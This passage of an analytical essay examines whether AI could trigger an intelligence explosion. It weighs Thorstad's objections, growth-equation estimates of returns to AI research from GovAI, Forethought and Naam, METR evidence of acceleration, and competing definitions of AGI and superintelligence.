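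Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Over the last few million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, while natural selection itself did not improve as a process. If each step up in intelligence had needed many times as much selection as the one before, progress should have slowed drastically, but it didn't. Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy, so each increase in size had to bring benefits that outweighed the extra energy used. Yudkowsky inferred that returns did not diminish steeply between the level of an ape and the level of a human. These gains came without feedback, since no ancestor used its bigger brain to redesign brains. If the gains were steady without feedback, adding it ought to make them accelerate.

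A reader in *Superintelligence 6* made a related argument from the history of life. More complex organisms have smaller populations and longer generations, so evolution has had fewer and fewer individuals and generations to act on, yet intelligence has probably risen faster and faster.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the effort stayed the same. Another reader noted that we don't know how strongly selection favoured intelligence at different times. Once our ancestors had language and tools, intelligence may have become much more useful, and selection for it much stronger. Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees also comes from knowledge that people pass on to one another, rather than from improvements in the brain. The evidence does count against the idea that intelligence gets prohibitively hard to improve somewhere just above the apes, but it doesn't cover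 improvements beyond the human level, which premise 3 is about.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough philosophical criticism of the argument. David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the next claim, that a sustained period of accelerating growth will then leave machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper of the same title, he called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the journal version he calls them "undersupported", which is a more modest charge because a claim can lack good support and still be true.

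He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The evidence must show that growth would stay fast across many orders of magnitude, so a few suggestive considerations or proof that very fast growth is possible aren't enough. Rapid growth often slows. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to data on the world's population, and the curve became infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

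But the same example shows that accelerating growth isn't unheard of, since population growth accelerated for an extremely long time before the pattern broke. So someone who predicts that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice needs much better evidence than someone who predicts a few years of accelerating progress.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the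 industry kept up its pace by spending far more. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problem is hard no matter who works on it.

He is probably right about that, but progress wouldn't necessarily slow down, because better AI would also increase the amount of research done. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the research done per month. Progress will then accelerate if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slow if it needs more than twice as much. For example, if the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research, it will take only three quarters as long as the last, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If it needs three times as much, it will take one and a half times as long.

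So the objection holds only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that remains true once AI does the research, AI progress would accelerate. Thorstad's figures on drugs and crops don't help settle this, because better drugs and crops don't add to research effort as better AI would.

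### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single slow step can hold back a whole process. If a program has ten parts that each take the same time, and nine of them become instantaneous, the program runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some parts of AI research to stay slow in this way. Mining, power stations and chip factories all take time, and he doubts anyone could make every one of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Some algorithms may also be close to the best possible already.

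This is a strong reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios, including Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would take minutes, hours or days. It is a weaker reason to doubt slower ones, since even a tenfold speed-up of AI research would be enormous. Researchers can also depend less on whatever is scarce, for instance by running smaller experiments. Forethought names two main obstacles to an explosion in software alone. A fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress, but thinks that AI researchers might find ways around them. How far they could do so is an empirical question that a general principle about bottlenecks can't settle.

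Physical limits are harder to get around. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, densely packed circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. Any route to better AI will eventually run into constraints like these, and he expects growth to slow while people look for ways past them.

Everyone in this debate accepts that there are limits, so the useful question is how far away they are. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the limits of physics. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics clearly allows human intelligence at a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses. Better software could bring machines closer to that efficiency without smaller transistors. Physical limits rule out infinite growth and may stop an explosion early, but their existence doesn't mean it would stop near the human level.

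### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If this pattern holds, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing resources to grow faster than exponentially.

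Ord shows that the chess example is flawed because Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a gap of 800 points the ratio is a hundred to one, and with 1,200 it is a thousand to one. If a chess program gains 50 points a year, a graph of its rating is a straight line, but a graph of its odds against a fixed opponent, drawn from the same games, shows exponential growth, with the odds improving tenfold every eight years.

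We therefore can't tell from linear gains in Elo whether chess ability grew linearly or exponentially, because nothing about chess makes either the rating or the odds of winning the true measure of ability.

Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad. Small errors in a forecast grow exponentially, so each additional day of accurate prediction needs several times as much precision as the last. A farmer deciding when to harvest cares how many days ahead forecasts are accurate, and by that measure progress has been slow. But this is better evidence about the weather than about intelligence, since a superintelligence would also find it hard to forecast a month ahead.

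Thorstad anticipated the objection that his measures are imperfect, and invited his opponents to supply others that show consistent exponential growth. The time horizon measure that METR introduced in 2025 is now the obvious candidate. It has grown exponentially for years, though a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to all other work.

For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure of a system's ability is how much AI research it can do. A small improvement on some test strengthens the feedback loop a great deal if it lets the system do twice as much useful research, but a gain of 50 Elo points that doesn't help the system's designers doesn't strengthen it at all. Doubling efficiency could have the same effect as doubling a system's research output, without making any single system more intelligent, because the same chips could run twice as many copies.

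### One example and one trend

Thorstad also examines the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered for their growth assumptions, and this is the strongest part of his criticism. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but that it led to Turing designing a computer and the average human designing nothing important.

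Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet found the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Turing's machines couldn't design other machines either.

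Chalmers could answer part of this by talking only about design ability, as his version with G and H allows. But the Turing example would still show only that a talented designer can produce something important, while the argument requires a designer that produces a better designer. A modern defender would do better to leave Turing out and measure how much each generation of AI contributes to building the next.

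Bostrom argues from a trend instead of a single case. His claim that recalcitrance falls as 1/I assumes that machine capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. He considered this roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, combined with progress in software. Thorstad says Bostrom misreads the history, because the effort rose eighteen-fold and because chip capacity is not intelligence.

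The first mistake matters less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. If research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, the effort needed to add one more transistor still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Putting this into Bostrom's equation lowers the growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, still well above 1. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, and by that definition it fell. Thorstad concludes that it rose, which is true of the effort per doubling.

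The second mistake is serious. If machine intelligence rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of transistors, as the chess ratings might suggest, then it grew linearly while effort grew eighteen-fold. Recalcitrance therefore rose eighteen-fold too, and the equation gives growth slower than exponential. Whether the same history supports an explosion or rules one out depends on how intelligence is measured. Bostrom needed a reason to prefer the measure that supports an explosion, and Moore's law doesn't provide one.

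### Why an explosion could stop and still matter

A second post on the Princeton CITP blog argues that exponential growth alone isn't enough for an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, but it won't make its owner unimaginably rich. Computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades, which mattered a great deal but did not change the nature of human existence.

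The comparison with chips is a useful warning against assuming that all rapid growth is revolutionary, but it only goes so far, because faster chips mostly gave people better tools. A similar increase in the number of capable researchers would be a different kind of change and might take years instead of decades. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would then face major decisions much faster than its institutions can handle them, with little time to deliberate or learn by trial and error. This could happen without hyperbolic growth, and without machines becoming as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice.

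Thorstad doesn't really dispute this. He distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. So a reader could accept all five of his reasons and still think AI might speed up its own development several times over.

### Which premises carry the dispute

Some steps of the argument are true by definition or by arithmetic. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any human because he defined it that way, and repeated gains of a fixed percentage will eventually exceed any finite level. Choosing a measure of intelligence is also partly a conceptual matter, although the choice affects what the evidence seems to show.

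The rest of the argument is empirical, including one step that can look true by definition. Chalmers defines AI+ only as AI that is more intelligent than any human, so whether it is also better at designing AI is a question of fact. Whether people will build human-level AI and whether their method will extend a little further are also questions of fact, but Thorstad is willing to grant much of this. He and the argument's defenders disagree mainly about premise 3, specifically the proportionality thesis. They dispute whether each gain in AI's ability to do research keeps producing another gain of similar size, for how many rounds, and how quickly. Settling this requires measurements of how much additional research each improvement in AI requires and how much research the improved AI can do, not general arguments about fishing ponds, Turing or the evolution of the brain.

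## Estimates of whether AI research would sustain an explosion

Most attempts to measure whether AI research could feed on itself start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It relates technological progress to the number of researchers and to how much they have already discovered. In the notation that Ord uses, it is:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

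The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much duplicated work and time spent coordinating reduce the benefit of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much. The parameter β (beta) measures how fast the easy ideas run out. If it is 0.4, the monthly percentage improvement in A from the same researchers falls by about a quarter once A has doubled.

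With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially anyway because it allowed the population, and with it the research workforce, to keep growing.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. AI labour therefore equals compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. (Solomonoff and Moravec made the same move in their models of computers that design computers.) Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

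rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, and p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when r does, and progress then accelerates. Here are two made-up cases:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
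| Growth exponent (p) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| When A doubles, extra labour multiplies the growth rate by | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| When A doubles, harder ideas multiply the growth rate by | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Net change in the growth rate | 15% faster | 13% slower |
| Successive doubling times, in months | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |

Researchers can estimate r more easily than λ or β separately. The equation implies that if a research workforce grows at a steady rate, software efficiency will eventually grow r times as fast. For example, a field whose workforce doubles every two years while its software doubles in efficiency every year has an r of about 2. Researchers can therefore compare the two growth rates in fields where people did all the work, then calculate what would happen if AI did the work instead.

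### What past software progress implies

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for Forethought in 2025. They gathered evidence on how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which would put r above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, without new chips.

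The GovAI paper of September 2026 uses values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one of the three lies entirely above 1, so the data favour acceleration but are far from establishing it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson himself helped write the GovAI paper, so it is not a fully independent check on Forethought's result.

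GovAI calculates that if AI did all the research, and r stayed at these levels with no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
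3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training.
4. The pace is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. The paper rounds this up to nine, which take about 17 months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the same curve has a vertical asymptote at 19 months. In this equation the pace is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote, so it always reaches ten times its starting value when 90% of the time has passed, which here is about month 17. GovAI acknowledges that the model breaks down in the limit. Someone who expects it to break down well before month 19 has some reason to doubt the estimate for month 17 too.

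The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because Jones's parameter describes researchers getting in one another's way, and Ord gives its maximum as 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Perhaps researchers in these fields do help one another that much, but something else, such as compute, may have grown alongside the workforce and contributed to the result.

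The date depends much more on r than on λ. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If r also falls to 1.1, it takes five and a half years and about 37 doublings, which is nearly all the growth that Forethought thinks software has room for.

### A burst of progress without an explosion

GovAI's calculation assumes that research starts at today's pace, as if AI researchers replaced human ones without changing total output. In practice, output could rise greatly. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an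 AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

A jump of this size could matter even if r is below 1. In the weaker case in the table (λ = 0.3, β = 0.5), a company that went from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 20 million would have 10,000 times the labour and make progress about 16 times as fast. The pace would then fall by 13% with each doubling of software efficiency, returning to its original level after 20 doublings, when software would be a million times as efficient. If doublings took 4.5 months before the jump, these 20 would take about two and a half years, compared with seven and a half at the old pace.

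An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration under full automation but still allows a large burst of progress. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

GovAI points out that economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year. Some research problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and twenty million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

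### Whether experiments can keep up

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, each a hundredth of the effective size of its largest training run. If its software then becomes twice as efficient, an experiment of the same effective size as before needs half as many chips. The company can now run 2,000 of them a month, enough for twice as many AI researchers.

But the largest training run on those chips has also doubled in effective size. If experiments are informative only at a hundredth of that size, they have to double in size too, and the company can still run only 1,000. Twice as many researchers then share the same number of experiments. If progress depended on the number of experiments alone, the growth exponent would fall back to 1 − β, and progress would slow down no matter how many researchers there were.

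Forethought answers the compute objection by pointing out that past improvements in algorithms made experiments more efficient. That answer works in the first version of the example but not in the second. According to GovAI, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found much the same split. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

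Nobody has established how much small experiments reveal about what works at the largest scale. They may reveal little, but developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolations. AI researchers might also find methods that need less compute, or algorithms they can work out without experiments. GovAI wants companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on those figures.

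Training time is a separate problem, since a large training run can take three months or more. In GovAI's calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, the pace would level off at one and a half times today's. However, a single run can produce more than one doubling, and companies can keep improving a model after its main training. Forethought suggests that more efficient training could also shorten the runs. These workarounds weaken the objection, but GovAI has no direct evidence of how much.

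Data could be another limit. GovAI expects the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a program can check the answers. Much of AI research suits this method, since an AI system can make a change and measure whether it helped. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive, so an explosion that began in AI research might not bring equally fast gains there.

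Some parts of research may also resist automation. Davidson and others found in July 2026 that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but GovAI knows of no data on which tasks will stay difficult. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people understand well enough to specify. People would then remain a bottleneck, because they would still do the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. He also thinks a field can slow down while its individual researchers become more productive, particularly if they all use similar models and their ideas become more alike.

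### More labour or more intelligence

The substitution L = C × A works best when A measures how efficiently a finished model uses compute to run. If a model needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. But the published estimates of r use training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company a better model for the same compute, not more copies. To apply the estimates, GovAI has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, which it calls "potentially questionable".

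Such models describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of adding labour and raising intelligence. GovAI makes the related point that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would add more to research than the equation allows.

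Ord's lower bound depends on an estimate of r that may be too high. Compute grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger machines. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they don't. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

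Estimates can also err in the other direction, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training and better software around the finished model. Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. That omission could make r too high or too low, depending on which group grew faster.

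### Why Naam finds the loop too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, a very different result from the one GovAI reached in the same month. He still expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

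If the strength of the loop means r, with 1 as the threshold for an explosion, Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2. This is below all three intervals that GovAI reports, so the two are probably not measuring the same thing in the same way.

They probably differ partly in how much credit they give researchers. Suppose software efficiency doubles three times while the research workforce doubles twice, so that r appears to be 1.5. If two of those doublings were possible only because companies had more compute, researchers deserve credit for just one, and r is 0.5. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. GovAI accepts that growing compute could have inflated its figures, but doesn't correct for it.

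Compute alone would have to account for around nine tenths of the progress to bring GovAI's average down to Naam's level, which seems like a lot. The estimates may also differ because they assume AI does different shares of the research. GovAI's figures apply once AI does all of it, while Naam calls the "current" feedback loop too weak, though he also doubts that full automation would lead to a runaway explosion.

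To include this in the equation, let s be the weight of AI in research labour, so that doubling the AI labour multiplies the total by 2 to the power s. The growth exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β, and progress accelerates only if s times r is above 1. With GovAI's average r of about 1.39, s has to exceed 0.72. If s were only 0.1, the loop's strength would be about 0.14, within Naam's range, even though full automation would still set off an explosion.

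So Naam could be right about the current loop and GovAI right about what comes later. GovAI agrees that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold, but thinks newer systems are probably approaching it. This view comes from a July 2026 paper by nine economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper sets a fairly demanding threshold, requiring that AI be able to keep accelerating progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input.

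### Evidence that progress has accelerated

In September 2026 Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration. Six weeks later METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

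Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments might still have contributed. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

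Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence for acceleration is reasonably good, but it can't support a date that precise. The doubling could be a one-off, and METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

There is a similar dispute about OpenAI. On 24 November METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during the first and largest stage of its training. The jump begins around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the timing fits an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI also had plenty of room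 to increase its training compute. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation. That seems fair, because a backlog of human work would produce a sudden jump without any feedback loop, and the jump would not repeat.

METR's time horizons have also accelerated, doubling about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024, according to GovAI. But Naam compares them with internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's horizons would predict.

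These findings can all be true, because they concern different parts of the loop. Anthropic's benchmark scores measure how good each new model is, while OpenAI's internal data come closer to measuring how much research a model can do. The equation L = C × A assumes the two rise together. If models are improving quickly on well-specified tasks but more slowly at actual research, each gain in A adds less labour than the equation implies, and the loop is weaker than an r estimated from software efficiency suggests.

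## Superiority at some tasks and superiority in general

AI systems can improve faster at well-specified tasks than at actual research because ability at one kind of work doesn't always carry over to another. This matters for Good's argument, which begins with a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. No list of record scores can show that such a machine exists, because the list covers only activities in which the machine was tested and did well.

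### Peak, breadth and reliability

People who call a machine superhuman may be referring to how well it performs at its best, how many domains it performs that well in, or how reliably it does so. Narrow superiority means performing better than the best humans on particular tasks or in one domain. General superiority means doing so across nearly all cognitive domains, including unfamiliar ones. However well a system performs in one domain, it is not generally superior if it lacks this breadth. For example, a chess program could beat the world champion every time and still be unable to plan a holiday.

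Reliability is easier to overlook. Suppose a system tries an unsolved mathematical problem a thousand times and solves it once. If a computer can check every attempt, the 999 failures waste only time and electricity, and the system has done something no human has. But if a system answers medical questions correctly nine times out of ten, and nobody can tell which answer is wrong, its users have to check all ten.

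Average scores hide how uneven a model's performance can be. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly, then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that results can also vary widely when a tester repeats the same question, especially if the task has many steps. Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme found that as tasks get harder and models reason for longer, a larger share of their errors comes from inconsistency rather than systematic bias. So a system may be least dependable on the hard problems that people would most like a superhuman mind to solve.

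### How researchers define generality

Most definitions of generality concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", arranges AI systems in a grid. The rows rank performance against adults who have the relevant skill, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

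| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | In the top 10% | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | In the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None (this would be superintelligence) |

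A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. In 2023, language models wrote short essays as well as a competent adult, but they stayed at the emerging level because they did worse at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks belong in the set, or what share of them a system has to pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either.

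Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed replacing the two columns with several levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they objected to the grid because it treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. The objection is fair when the grid is applied to today's language models, which can do far more kinds of task than any chess program but far fewer than the right-hand column requires.

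François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because developers can give a program skill at any known task by building in their own knowledge or adding training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores an enormous table of video game situations, each with a good move, and looks up the closest match. With enough entries it could play superbly, but it would be useless for anything the table didn't cover.

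On Chollet's view, a fair comparison must account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new task was from the old ones. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after ten thousand years, the first is more intelligent. Generality is then a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. Even human intelligence is specialised, because people are good at the kinds of problem that humans have needed to solve and poor at most other possible problems.

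In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

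Developers can partly hide a weakness like that by giving the model a huge amount of text to read each time it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

A simple sum can hide the same weakness. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired, so Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares ways of combining the scores. GPT-5's total falls from 57% to zero when the sum is replaced by a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

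*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. It uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In the report's example, the machine has to do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

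They explicitly rule out AlphaGo and AlphaFold as superintelligences because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. By their definitions, then, a system can be superhuman at many tasks when it has only just reached the ordinary human level overall, or hasn't reached it yet.

### Where the definitions disagree

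| Definition | Standard of comparison | Effect of one severe weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | Rules the machine out |
| Superhuman general level in the 2023 grid | Every human | Allowed if the machine passes a very high share of tasks |
| Chollet's intelligence | Efficiency at learning within a chosen range of tasks | Lowers the result |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A well-educated adult | Costs up to 10 points out of 100, so the system falls short of AGI |
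| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | Tens of thousands of experts | Allowed if such weaknesses are very rare |

Good's definition is stricter than Genewein and colleagues' in one respect and looser in another. A machine that surpassed every group of experts at everything except writing jokes would not meet Good's definition, if joke-writing is an intellectual activity. A machine that was far better than any individual at everything, but not as good as ten thousand specialists working together, would meet Good's definition but not theirs.

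A deeper disagreement concerns learning. A machine might outdo every human at all existing kinds of intellectual work but need a million examples to learn anything new. Chollet would rate its intelligence as low. Hendrycks and colleagues would take off points for memory and for adapting to new problems. Under the 2023 grid, the machine would probably not count as fully general, because a general system must be able to learn new skills.

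Chollet's definition is the best of these for predicting how a system will cope with something unfamiliar. It is less useful for judging what a system can do now, because a developer with enough money can train a system in many skills even if it learns them very inefficiently.

All of these definitions also rely on a comparison with humans that nobody can make entirely precise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to be a formal criterion. This makes the term unsuitable for proving theorems about AGI, but researchers can still test a machine against a particular group of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat 99% of that sample at everything and still be worse than the world's best specialists, so even a perfect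 result on their proposed tests would not show that a system is superintelligent.

### From one talent to general ability

A common mistake about superhuman machines has this form:

1. People who excel at chess are generally able.
2. This machine excels at chess.
3. Therefore this machine is generally able.

The first statement is roughly true, but only because of how people get good at chess. A strong player has had to concentrate, plan, study and learn from defeats, and can use the same abilities elsewhere. Chollet points out that skill is evidence of general ability only when the player had to use general ability to acquire it. A machine may have acquired the skill in some other way.

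In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. The computer scientist Allen Newell had written in 1973 that chess involves planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning, and many researchers had assumed that a machine would need all of these to play well. Neither Deep Blue nor the method used to build it was much use for anything except similar games.

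AlphaGo is a better case for the inference, because it learned much of its skill. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor AlphaZero taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself. Yet in 2019 Chollet wrote that neither had found a use outside board games. Researchers later adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices, so the method was more general than the program that played Go. But the researchers had to see the connection and rebuild the system for its new task.

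Neither machine was perfectly reliable even at its own game. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each lost one game in the matches they won against Kasparov and Lee. Morris and colleagues placed both at the virtuoso level, one level below superhuman, though they called their placements approximate.

OpenAI's system Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. A human champion would have adapted to the new tactics and learned the other characters without starting again.

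The inference might still work for modern language models, which learn from text about almost everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 language models and five benchmarks. This suggests that abilities are more closely correlated in these models than in people.

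This doesn't justify the inference, for two reasons. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, and developers train them on much the same text, so scores on different tests would rise together even if no single ability explained them. More importantly, a correlation only shows that the models rank in a similar order on each test. Suppose three models beat 90%, 95% and 99% of people at algebra, and 5%, 10% and 15% of people at managing a project. The models rank in the same order on both skills, but even the best of them is worse than most people at managing a project.

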